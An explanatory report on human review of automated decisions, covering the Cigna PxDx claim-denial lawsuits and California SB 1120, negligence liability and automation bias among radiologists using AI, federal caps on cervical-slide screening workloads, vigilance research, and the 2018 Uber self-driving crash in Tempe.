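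A fiduciary under ERISA must run a plan according to its terms and in the interest of its members. The patients alleged that Cigna's policies required a medical director to decide medical necessity. Cigna replied that it had met this requirement because doctors used PxDx. Courts often defer to an administrator's interpretation of a plan, and Judge Drozd assumed that the most deferential standard applied. He still rejected Cigna's reading, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", because he thought it conflicted with the plain language of the plan.

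The unfair competition claim relied on a California statute that allows only a licensed physician or another competent licensed health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Cigna made the same argument and lost again. Drozd added that doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm. He was therefore willing to treat short review times as evidence that the doctors had not made the decisions they signed.

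Cigna also argued that ERISA overrides the California statute. ERISA overrides most state laws that relate to employee benefit plans, but not those that regulate insurance, and Drozd held that the statute falls within this exception. He reasoned in part that an insurer is likely to pay more claims if a clinician actually reviews them. The exception generally does not help members of plans that employers fund themselves, even if an insurer administers the plan.

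Drozd ruled only on the pleadings. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law. The judge does not decide the merits, as Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) points out. Drozd did not find that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim or that they broke any law.

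He considered evidence only on whether PxDx had handled the claims of three plaintiffs, including Kisting-Leung. A Cigna medical officer stated under oath that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that these three had received none. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna routinely concealed its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence of it, so they lost on this point.

### Where the two lawsuits stand

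The plaintiffs decided not to amend their complaint. In its answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. Two named plaintiffs, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch, were still in the case in August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents.

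The plaintiffs want to represent everyone whose claims Cigna denied in this way, so they need the court to certify a class. Few people would sue alone over a bill of a few hundred dollars. Under the timetable both sides proposed in August, the plaintiffs' request for certification was due on 29 October 2026, Cigna's response is due on 11 January 2027, and the plaintiffs' reply is due on 15 March. The court is therefore unlikely to rule on the request before spring 2027. It had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027.

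Cigna's lawyers argue that the patients' situations differ too much for a class action. They say that each test has its own coverage policy, some patients appealed, and many who used doctors in Cigna's network should never have received a bill. The plaintiffs respond that Cigna put all of them through the same process, with no individual decision by a doctor. Their argument is stronger if Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches, because that practice would have affected every patient alike. If the doctors examined each claim, the court might have to do the same.

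A similar case, *Snyder v. Cigna*, began in Connecticut federal court in November 2023. In March 2024, Cigna asked the court to dismiss it, according to *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (Law360, 2023). The lawyers in the two cases share documents and question Cigna's witnesses jointly, and they scheduled questioning of the company's remaining representative for 13 to 15 October 2026. *Snyder* is also a proposed class action, and certification may be difficult. In 2023, a Connecticut federal judge refused to certify a class in a different case about Cigna's health plans because the plaintiffs had not shown that they had enough in common, according to *Connecticut Federal Judge Denies Class Certification In ERISA Suit Against Cigna* (Mealey's, 2023).

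### Laws that reserve denials for clinicians

When the PxDx lawsuits began, California law already reserved decisions on medical necessity for licensed clinicians, according to a State Assembly analysis. Senate Bill 1120, signed in September 2024, added rules on software, but it came too late to apply to the denials in *Kisting-Leung*, which date from 2023 or earlier.

*California SB 1120* (2024), available in full in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, bars an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician must make the decision "by reviewing and considering" what the patient's doctor recommended, the patient's clinical history "as applicable", and the individual circumstances. The law also covers reviews that take place after treatment, as PxDx reviews did. Cigna could not avoid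 the law by denying that PxDx is AI or an algorithm, because PxDx would still be a software tool.

The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024) notes that SB 1120's requirement for individual decisions matches federal guidance for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of standard Medicare. Maryland requires insurers' doctors to be objective and flexible when they evaluate a case under an employer's group plan. The state's insurance regulator told ProPublica that a medical director who was "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty complying.

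### Whether a one-second signature breaks the law

The older California wording specifies who may deny a claim, and a doctor who signs after one second arguably satisfies it. Drozd disagreed, but he had to infer from the speed that the software had made the decision. SB 1120 makes that inference easier because it lists what the doctor must review, including the patient's history and circumstances, which nobody can consider in one second, especially without opening the file.

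An insurer could still use the words "as applicable" to argue that a patient's history is irrelevant to a routine blood test and that the diagnosis code describes the circumstances well enough. This defence is weak for a doctor who signed in one second, since the doctor must still consider the individual case, but it might succeed for one who spent 30 seconds reading the claim form. SB 1120 sets no minimum review time and, unlike the US rule on laboratory slides, no limit on how many cases one person may review in a day. Laws that require meaningful human involvement in automated decisions raise a similar problem.

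The law also applies only to decisions about medical necessity. Cigna told one of the *Kisting-Leung* plaintiffs that a procedure code was "missing or invalid", an administrative reason. If insurers described mismatches between tests and diagnoses as coding errors, they might avoid a clinician's review. A regulator would then have to decide whether the coding rule was really a medical judgement.

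Patients have difficulty proving a breach. A denial letter does not show how long the doctor spent on the claim, and three of the six plaintiffs in *Kisting-Leung* could not even show that PxDx had handled their claims. The insurer holds the records, and patients can normally obtain them only if their lawsuit gets far enough for the court to order disclosure. The 1.2-second figure became public because ProPublica obtained internal documents.

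California's regulators are in a better position because SB 1120 lets them inspect an insurer's software. The Department of Managed Health Care must check compliance during its regular surveys of health plans, and its director can fine a plan for each failure, which could become expensive for a plan that issues tens of thousands of denials a month. A wilful violation of the act that governs these plans is a crime, according to the official text reproduced by NCOIL (2025), an organisation of state legislators who work on insurance. The law also requires the plan to give the patient's doctor the name and direct telephone number of the clinician responsible for a denial.

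Regulators who use these powers should not rely on review time alone, because a long review does not prove that anyone read the file, even though a very short one is good evidence that nobody did. The override rate, which is the share of the software's proposed denials that doctors reject, would be a useful second measure. Cigna's scorecards counted denials, so they do not show how often a doctor looked at a mismatch and decided that Cigna should pay.

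## Radiologists who read scans with AI

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, look at the scans they report on, whereas patients accuse Cigna's doctors of signing denials without opening a file. Many radiologists now work with an AI system that analyzes the same scan, and their legal difficulty arises when they disagree with its findings.

When AI flags bleeding in a brain scan, a radiologist who overrules it may miss a real bleed, while one who accepts a false alarm may expose a healthy patient to unnecessary treatment. AI may also miss a tumour, and a radiologist who trusts its result will delay the patient's care. Whichever mistake the radiologist makes, the patient can argue that a careful doctor would have decided differently. A doctor who avoids AI altogether may also face criticism for not using an available tool, as Browne Jacobson's *Damned if they do, damned if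 they don't* points out.

### The legal test for doctors

Under the test English courts apply from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the doctor's practice as proper. The patient in *Bolam* was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy given without relaxant drugs or restraint. He lost because acceptable practice varied at the time. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords made clear that judges can reject a medical opinion that has no logical basis.

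Courts also look at clinical guidelines, especially those of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). According to Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, following these guidelines is strong evidence of reasonable practice, and a doctor who departs from them needs an explanation.

US law traditionally judged doctors by customary practice, but it has moved towards a standard based on what a competent physician would do in the circumstances (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). A lay jury usually decides after hearing medical experts hired by each side. In Germany, the opinion of an independent, court-appointed expert is often decisive.

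A radiologist has a duty to review the whole scan. CMS's *A warning to those reporting on diagnostic imaging* describes an English case about hip dysplasia on x-rays that doctors had ordered for another reason. The court rejected any suggestion that the radiologists could review only part of the image. The case did not involve AI, but by the same reasoning a radiologist cannot check only the spot the AI has marked.

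### The UK statement on AI harms

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement, by Lavy and colleagues, addresses both sides of the dilemma. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and one of England's most senior judges, chairs the taskforce (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026), which may add weight to its guidance.

Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* includes, as an example of negligence, a radiologist who fails to use an AI system that is extremely effective at finding tumours and available at a reasonable cost. The example fits a hospital better than an individual radiologist, who rarely chooses which software the hospital buys. In *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the law firm Clyde & Co expects *Bolam* to remain central to clinical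 negligence. A radiologist who works without AI would then have a defence for as long as a responsible body of colleagues does the same and can give logical reasons.

Doctors who use an AI tool without understanding it well enough are also at risk. But a doctor who reasonably relied on an AI that was wrong has not breached the duty, so the claim against them fails. The patient might then bring a claim against the developer. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, but it probably does not cover software sold by itself. A scanner with built-in AI might be covered, so a patient's rights could depend on whether the hospital bought the tool separately. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, is reviewing whether to change the Act's definition of a product.

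A patient usually does better to sue the hospital, because it cannot delegate its duty to patients. An NHS trust that has to pay for harm from a defective diagnostic tool can ask the developer to contribute to the damages, according to *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026). The trust's duty makes it liable for a contractor's negligence, so the patient may still have to show that the developer was negligent.

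### Whether doctors must follow a more accurate machine

Some AI systems now find more cancers than a human reader. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's system on 115,973 mammograms (breast x-rays) from five NHS screening services. Of all cancers found at screening or during 39 months of follow-up, the AI detected 54.1 per cent and the first human reader detected 43.7 per cent. The AI correctly cleared 94.3 per cent of women without cancer, compared with 95.2 per cent for the human reader.

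Berz argues that a doctor who disagrees with an AI system is not automatically negligent. The legal test is whether the doctor made a reasonable choice, which may differ from the choice that is right most often. A system that is more accurate than the average doctor may not be more accurate than a particular doctor on a particular patient. Its average accuracy may also hide poor results for patients who were rare in its training data. Doctors often cannot tell how likely the system is to be wrong in a particular case, so they cannot properly weigh the risk of disagreeing with it.

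The Google study partly supports this argument. When the researchers ran the system at 12 working sites, the mammograms differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to reset its threshold for flagging cancer. A radiologist at one of those sites would have had good reason to doubt the published accuracy. But the researchers found no systematic differences in performance between demographic groups, so the concern about concealed harm is weaker for this system.

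Berz argues that a doctor can have a duty to follow AI only if regulators have approved the tool, a body such as NICE has endorsed it, it suits the case, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it gave its answer. A doctor who then departs from its advice should give a more specific reason than general unease. The same endorsement protects a doctor who follows the tool, unless something about the patient contradicts its advice. If the tool detects no brain tumour but the patient's symptoms point to one, the doctor should investigate further.

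The requirement that doctors can understand the AI's answer is reasonable, because they may have to justify it to a court, but it is a weaker safeguard for patients. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a randomized experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the effect.

English courts can draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep evidence it had a duty to keep. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), an employer had not carried out compulsory noise measurements, so the court judged the employee's evidence more favourably. Berz thinks judges could treat a hospital the same way if it failed to preserve an AI output or the doctor's response to it. Clyde & Co advise clinicians who use chatbots to document the prompt, how they applied the answer to the patient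 and why they agreed with it.

### How mock jurors assign blame

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment on how AI affects blame, published in June 2025 by Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown, and colleagues. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two radiologists whose patients were suing them. One had missed bleeding in the brain and the other an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether the participant learned the AI's error rate.

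*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up study by the same group, had 282 participants and used only a brain-bleed case. The AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist found no bleeding. The patient then received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. Half of the participants read that the radiologist had examined the scan once, with the AI's result in view. The others read that the radiologist had examined it first without the AI's result and then again with it.

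| Version of the brain-bleed case | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| No AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors knew its error rate | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |
| **Sequel (AI found the bleed)** | |
| Radiologist read the scan once, with AI | 74.7% |
| Radiologist read it without AI, then with AI | 52.9% |

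The radiologist missed the same bleed in every version, so jurors were reacting to how the radiologist had worked and what the AI had found. In the first experiment, the share of jurors who sided with the patient was nearly 20 percentage points higher when the radiologist had disagreed with a correct AI than when the radiologist had used no AI. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the share was no higher than with no AI.

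The error rate in the third row is the false omission rate, the share of the AI's "normal" results that are wrong. Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI gets everything right and have more sympathy for a radiologist once they learn that it doesn't. Hospitals that want to use this defence will need reliable error rates for their own patients.

In the follow-up study, the radiologist missed the bleed on both readings, so the second reading did not help the patient. It still reduced the share of participants who sided with the patient by almost 22 percentage points, perhaps because it suggested independent judgement. Nobody knows whether a double reading would also reduce blame when the AI misses the abnormality, according to AJMC (2026), a journal on managed care. The experiments also did not test a case in which a patient was harmed because a radiologist accepted a false alarm.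 Participants judged a written summary, whereas a real jury hears from experts.

Physicians may share some of lay people's instincts about doctors who use AI. Tacconelli and colleagues asked 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to rate, from 1 to 7, how reasonable a doctor's decision was. The doctor's patient had ovarian cancer and came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended the standard dose, US adults rated accepting it 5.45 on average and rejecting it 4.74, while German physicians gave 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended the non-standard dose, accepting and rejecting it received similar ratings in every group. The US results matched those in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer,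 2021), which used the same scenario.

Together, the experiments suggest that a doctor who worries mainly about being sued should usually agree with the AI. Agreeing for this reason protects patients only when the AI is right. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026), a survey of 65 radiologists, found that 32.3 per cent were concerned about their legal position when they overrode the AI.

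### How well radiologists perform with AI

The strongest evidence in favour of AI comes from a Swedish breast-screening trial, reported by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read mammograms scoring up to 9 and two read those scoring 10. These radiologists also used the AI's output to support their decisions.

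Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for standard screening, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Both correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer. Cancers were found between screenings in 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer* (2026). That is roughly 82 women compared with 93, a difference that could be due to chance. Radiologists also had 44 per cent less reading to do with AI, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026).

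These results are a good reason to adopt AI in breast screening. However, they compare two complete ways of running a screening programme and do not show how often radiologists corrected the AI when it was wrong. Researchers can measure that only if they know when the AI is wrong, and many have planted the errors themselves.

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Dratsch and colleagues, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes it in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

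| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. But the researchers had made up the suggestions, and 12 of the 40 were wrong, a far higher error rate than a hospital would knowingly accept.

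A randomized trial with a real system found much less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, made 5,264 assessments with AI, which was wrong in 120 of them. In 12 of those 120 (10%), the researchers concluded that the pathologist had adopted the AI's mistake and become less accurate as a result. This rate probably understates how strongly wrong answers influence pathologists, because the 120 may include cases they would have got wrong anyway. The total harm was still small because the AI made few mistakes for them to copy.

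### Why average accuracy can rise while error-catching falls

In a study of skin disease, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology doctors to answer 16 questions each. The doctors recorded an answer, saw the AI's answer with links to its sources, and could then change their own, which makes it possible to separate the AI's benefit from its harm. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

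AI could change the result for the better only when the doctor was wrong and the AI right, which happened 171 times. It could mislead a doctor only when the doctor was right and the AI wrong, which happened 48 times:

Errors corrected: 171 × 64.3% = 110

Correct answers abandoned: 48 × 35.4% = 17

The doctors' average rose because they changed their minds more readily when the AI was right, and because they had far more opportunities to benefit from it than to be misled. But they became worse at catching the AI's mistakes. In 48 cases, the doctors had the right answer before seeing the AI's wrong one, and they kept it in only 31. Six other correct answers became wrong although the AI was right.

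A hospital deciding whether to buy the system would reasonably care about the overall gain, but a negligence claim is more likely to come from one of the 17 patients, since the 110 have no reason to sue.

As AI improves, average performance should keep rising, while each remaining error becomes harder to catch. Doctors who rarely see the AI fail have less reason to check it, and tired readers are especially likely to miss rare errors. Doctors may also lose skill. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) warns that pathologists who leave routine analysis to AI may lose the practice they need to recognise its mistakes. People also defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026).

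Automation bias also complicates the *Bolam* test, because a court must decide whether to compare the doctor with colleagues who read scans with AI or without it. In a pilot study of lung cancer detection, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, radiologists missed 2.7 per cent of abnormal chest x-rays without AI. When the AI wrongly reported no abnormality, they missed 20.7 to 33.0 per cent. A radiologist who missed a cancer after a false all-clear could argue that many competent colleagues would have done the same. The patient could reply that almost all of them would have found it without AI. The patient has the better argument, because at least two-thirds of the readings were correct despite the false all-clear, and because *Bolam* protects practices that responsible doctors consider proper, not mistakes they often make.

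### What might help doctors catch the AI's errors

Htin proposes that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Judging by the follow-up to Bernstein's experiment, this would probably help radiologists in court, but its value to patients is less certain. Chanda's doctors all recorded an answer first and still abandoned a correct one in 17 of 48 cases. Recording an answer first may have helped them somewhat, but the study had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer immediately. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed more accurately with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion. The doctors using AI did not clearly outperform the AI working alone.

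*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2026) recommends counting how often doctors change a right answer to a wrong one, which a hospital can do if it records their first judgements. These records can also become evidence against the doctor. A patient's lawyer could use one to show that a radiologist found a tumour and then deleted it from the report because the AI disagreed.

Another option is to keep the AI's result from the radiologists until they have finished their own readings. In ScreenTrustCAD, a study of breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any mammogram the AI scored above a set risk level went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had selected it, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. The AI could not influence the first readings, but the method still needs two radiologists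 for every mammogram, so hospitals that buy AI to save radiologists' time may be reluctant to use it.

Showing the AI's uncertainty is promising but has less evidence behind it. Gitau gives the example of a system that assigns a bone marrow cell a 52 per cent chance of being a plasma cell, which matters for diagnosing a blood cancer, and a 48 per cent chance of being something else. If the screen displays only "plasma cell", the pathologist cannot tell how uncertain the result was. Gitau recommends showing calibrated confidence, meaning that a system reporting 70 per cent confidence is right about 70 per cent of the time, and letting the system refer doubtful cases to an expert instead of giving an answer.

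Confidence scores might still make the remaining errors more persuasive, as source links did in Chanda's study. The links were useful evidence, because the AI was right on 92.9 per cent of questions where most of the doctors who rated its sources thought at least one supported its answer, and on 65.8 per cent of the others. But when the AI was wrong, doctors who had first answered correctly kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for the AI's answer, and in only 8 of 23 if they believed a source supported it. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the support at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference.

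Training has clear legal value, because a doctor who does not understand a tool will struggle to show that they used it carefully. It is harder to establish whether training reduces automation bias. Dratsch's results show that expertise in reading scans only partly protects against this bias, so training would probably have to include practice at catching the AI's mistakes.

A hospital could test whether such training works with planted errors, which are known mistakes inserted to measure whether the reviewer notices them. It could attach wrong AI results to old scans with an established diagnosis and count how many its radiologists corrected before and after training. This would put no current patient at risk. Hospitals cannot find this out by asking their staff, because few radiologists report being less careful when they use AI. In the survey of 65 radiologists, only four agreed that they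 scrutinised a scan less thoroughly after a negative AI result.

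## Fatigue: the cap on slide screening and the prosecution of a test driver

US federal law limits how many cervical smear slides one person may screen in a day, because tired or hurried screeners miss cancers, but it sets no daily limit on the scans a radiologist may read. Arizona prosecutors responded differently to a lapse of attention, charging the employee who was supposed to be watching the road when a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

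A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a sample of cells from the cervix. A cytotechnologist (called a screener here) searches each slide for abnormal cells, and there may be only a handful among tens of thousands of cells. Most slides are normal. If the screener misses an abnormal one, a treatable condition can develop into cancer.

### The scandal behind the cap

In 1987 the Wall Street Journal blamed missed cancers on excessive workloads, weak quality control and poorly educated staff. Congress held hearings the next spring and passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), according to a 2009 notice from the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, *Medicare, Medicaid, and Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Program*.

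Some laboratories paid screeners by the slide, which rewarded haste. Central Pathology, the largest Pap smear laboratory in Southern California, processed about 2,600 tests a day. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the laboratory required full-time screeners to read 100 slides a day and paid them $1 for each extra slide. Federal officials checked 1,200 of its specimens and found 45 errors, including missed cancers and false alarms. They stopped Medicare and Medi-Cal payments for its Pap smears, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tarzana Lab to Lose Medi-Cal, Medicare for Cancer Tests*. The company replied that an independent laboratory had reached different conclusions about the same 45 slides.

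California already had a limit of 75 slides a day, but it covered only what a laboratory could ask of a screener. Many laboratories got around the limit by paying per slide and letting screeners "volunteer" for more, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smears*.

### What the federal rule requires

The federal rule, 42 CFR 493.1274, closes that loophole by capping the total number of slides each person reads across all the laboratories that employ them. The current text allows at most 100 slides in any 24 hours. A screener must take at least an eight-hour workday to read that many, an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. Someone who screens for only four hours may read up to 50.

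Under the rule, 100 slides is an absolute maximum, and laboratories may not use it as a performance target. A technical supervisor, usually a pathologist, must set a lower limit for any screener whose results warrant one and reassess each screener's limit at least every six months.

To check screeners' accuracy, the laboratory must have a second qualified person review at least 10 per cent of the cervical cases they judged negative. The sample must include random cases and patients at higher risk, and the review must happen before patients get their results. When a patient turns out to have cancer or a serious precancerous change, the laboratory must also re-examine any normal slides it still holds from that patient's previous five years. It must record how many slides each person read and the hours they spent reading them, so an inspector can check the pace without having to prove carelessness.

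Regulators used these powers between 1992 and 1994 to close ten cytology laboratories as threats to public health, fewer than 1 per cent of those certified, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

### Counting slides when a machine selects the fields

The cap became harder to apply once machines did part of the search. An imaging system scans the slide and selects a small number of areas, called fields of view, for the screener to inspect (one common system selects 22). If all the fields look normal, the screener can report the slide as negative without examining the rest, but if any looks abnormal, the screener must examine the whole slide.

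The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first such system in 2003 with a limit of 200 slides a day and a competing one five years later with a limit of 170, according to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*. Laboratories counted their work in different ways, so in 2010 the FDA issued a single method:

| Type of review | Counts as |
|---|---|
| Whole slide only | 1 slide |
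| Selected fields only | 0.5 |
| Selected fields, then the whole slide | 1.5 |

In one of the FDA's examples, a screener reads 15 conventional smears and 20 other slides in full, inspects only the selected fields on 60 slides, and does both on another 20:

(15 × 1) + (20 × 1) + (60 × 0.5) + (20 × 1.5) = 95

The screener has handled 115 slides and can do ten more field-only reviews before reaching the cap. A screener who never needed to examine a whole slide could handle 200.

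This method gives a busy screener a reason to skip full examinations. Deciding that a slide needs one raises its count from 0.5 to 1.5, so the easiest way to get through more slides is to judge fewer of them suspicious.

### Whether the cap is too high

The figure of 100 came from expert consensus, as Gutierrez (2016) told a federal advisory committee on behalf of the FDA in *Cytology Workload Issues*. Later studies suggest that many screeners lose accuracy before they reach 100 slides.

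*Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick et al., 2010) reports an eight-week study of three screeners at an Indianapolis laboratory. The screeners used an imaging system and worked first at their usual pace, then as fast as they considered safe, and finally towards a goal about 15 per cent higher. Colleagues rescreened all 9,667 slides.

| | Usual pace | Fastest phase |
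|---|---|---|
| Slides a day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides examined in full | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides reported as abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| False-negative rate | 3.8% | 7.0% |

The rise in false negatives, from 11 slides to 21, could be due to chance. The fall in abnormal reports is stronger evidence, although the individual screeners' counts give 8.6 per cent in the fastest phase, not 8.3.

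These figures count every slide as one. Under the FDA's method, the daily workload rose from about 66 to about 83, so the screeners found fewer abnormalities while still well within the legal cap. Fatigue was probably not the main cause, because they spent less time screening each day in the fastest phase than at their usual pace. They were rushing, and in interviews they described ignoring subtle signs that would normally have made them examine the whole slide. Two used timers to keep up. Sometimes they could not remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. They had set themselves a quota, although nobody had required one.

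The study covered only three screeners at one laboratory, but Elsheikh (2015) reports that a similar study of another three, using the competing system, had similar results. According to the same paper, the American Society of Cytopathology recommended in 2011 that a laboratory's screeners average no more than 70 slides a day, counted by the FDA's method, and spend at most seven hours a day screening. It also recommended that they fully examine at least 15 per cent of machine-imaged slides or twice the laboratory's rate of abnormal results, whichever is higher. This minimum would remove much of the incentive to skip full examinations.

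Slower work may also improve manual screening. *Assessment of manual workload limits in gynecologic cytology* compared three large trials of imaging systems. When manual screeners read no more than 50 slides a day, for under six hours and with at least six minutes on each slide, they were significantly more sensitive to some abnormal cells than the automated systems were.

The FDA also has contrary evidence, from a newer system in which AI selects images of suspicious cells. Its *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* counts each review as half a slide, which again permits 200 a day. In the trial, 12 screeners had median review times ranging from 46 to 148 seconds, and the faster ones were about as accurate as the slower ones. Reviewers also recognised more of the serious precancerous changes with the AI than with manual screening.

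The trial does not establish that 200 reviews a day are safe. A naturally fast screener may be very skilled, and the trial did not test what happens when an employer asks a slower one to speed up. Abnormal cases were also more common in the trial (31 to 39 per cent) than among the slides in Indianapolis (about 10 per cent), and people search better when they expect to find something.

Screeners objected when the government proposed to test them at the legal maximum speed. Consumer groups had sued because the annual proficiency test allowed 12 minutes a slide, while screeners working at the cap had 4.8. In 1995 a court agreed that the test did not reflect normal working conditions, as the law required, and the government proposed to speed it up. According to CMS, nearly all of about 760 comments opposed the change. Some commenters pointed out that tests contain more abnormal slides than daily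 work and that the cap was never meant as a target. An appeal court then let the government justify the slower test instead, and the government withdrew its proposal in 2000.

The cap is probably too high for a normal day's work. That would matter less if supervisors set sensible limits for each screener, but the FDA warned in 2010 that they were not. New York has had a stricter maximum of 80 cervical slides a day, which a laboratory director can raise to 96 for an accurate screener. Proposed revisions in the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) appear to raise the maximum to 100 for everyone, which goes against most of the research on accuracy.

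### Experiments on vigilance and rare targets

A cap on slides addresses haste and long hours, but people also miss things because the things are rare or the watch is long. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, demonstrated the effect of time in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Servicemen watched a pointer that moved one step a second and pressed a key when it jumped two, which happened 12 times each half hour. They missed about 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three. When Mackworth alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests, the decline largely disappeared.

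Apart from fatigue, people miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled airport baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. They had become used to answering "no" and gave up searching sooner.

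Professional training does not prevent this. In *Prevalence of Abnormalities Influences Cytologists' Error Rates* (2011), Evans, Tambouret and colleagues tested cytologists on images of cervical cells. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) compared how radiologists read the same mammograms in a laboratory test, where half the images showed cancer, and in ordinary screening, where cancer was rare.

| People searching | Missed when half the images were abnormal | Missed when few were |
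|---|---|---|
| Cytologists in Boston | 17% | 30% |
| Cytologists in South Yorkshire | 27% | 42% |
| Radiologists reading mammograms | 12% | 30% |

The two groups of cytologists saw different images, so their results do not show that one group was better. Within each group, the miss rate rose by more than half when abnormalities became rare. An employer who tests reviewers on material full of errors will therefore overestimate the share of errors they catch at work. Planted errors give a better estimate if they are rare and mixed into ordinary work.

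The effect of time is less certain outside the laboratory. In a 2016 trial covering about 1.2 million women, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had the two readers of each batch of English mammograms work through it in opposite orders, so that they would not both be tired for the same patients. This did not increase cancer detection. Readers may not tire much over a short batch, or having a second reader may already compensate for any fatigue. Either way, the result is a reason not to apply Mackworth's figures directly to skilled work with varied material.

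### The death in Tempe

Watching a self-driving car is closer to Mackworth's task, because the operator has little to do for hours and then may have to react within seconds. On the night of 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was alone in an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 39 miles an hour when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

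The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign legal liability, reported in November 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never identified her as a pedestrian, partly because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. It kept changing how it classified her and failed to predict her path. Uber had also programmed it to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms, and had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever the computer was driving. Vasquez received an audible warning 0.2 seconds before the impact.

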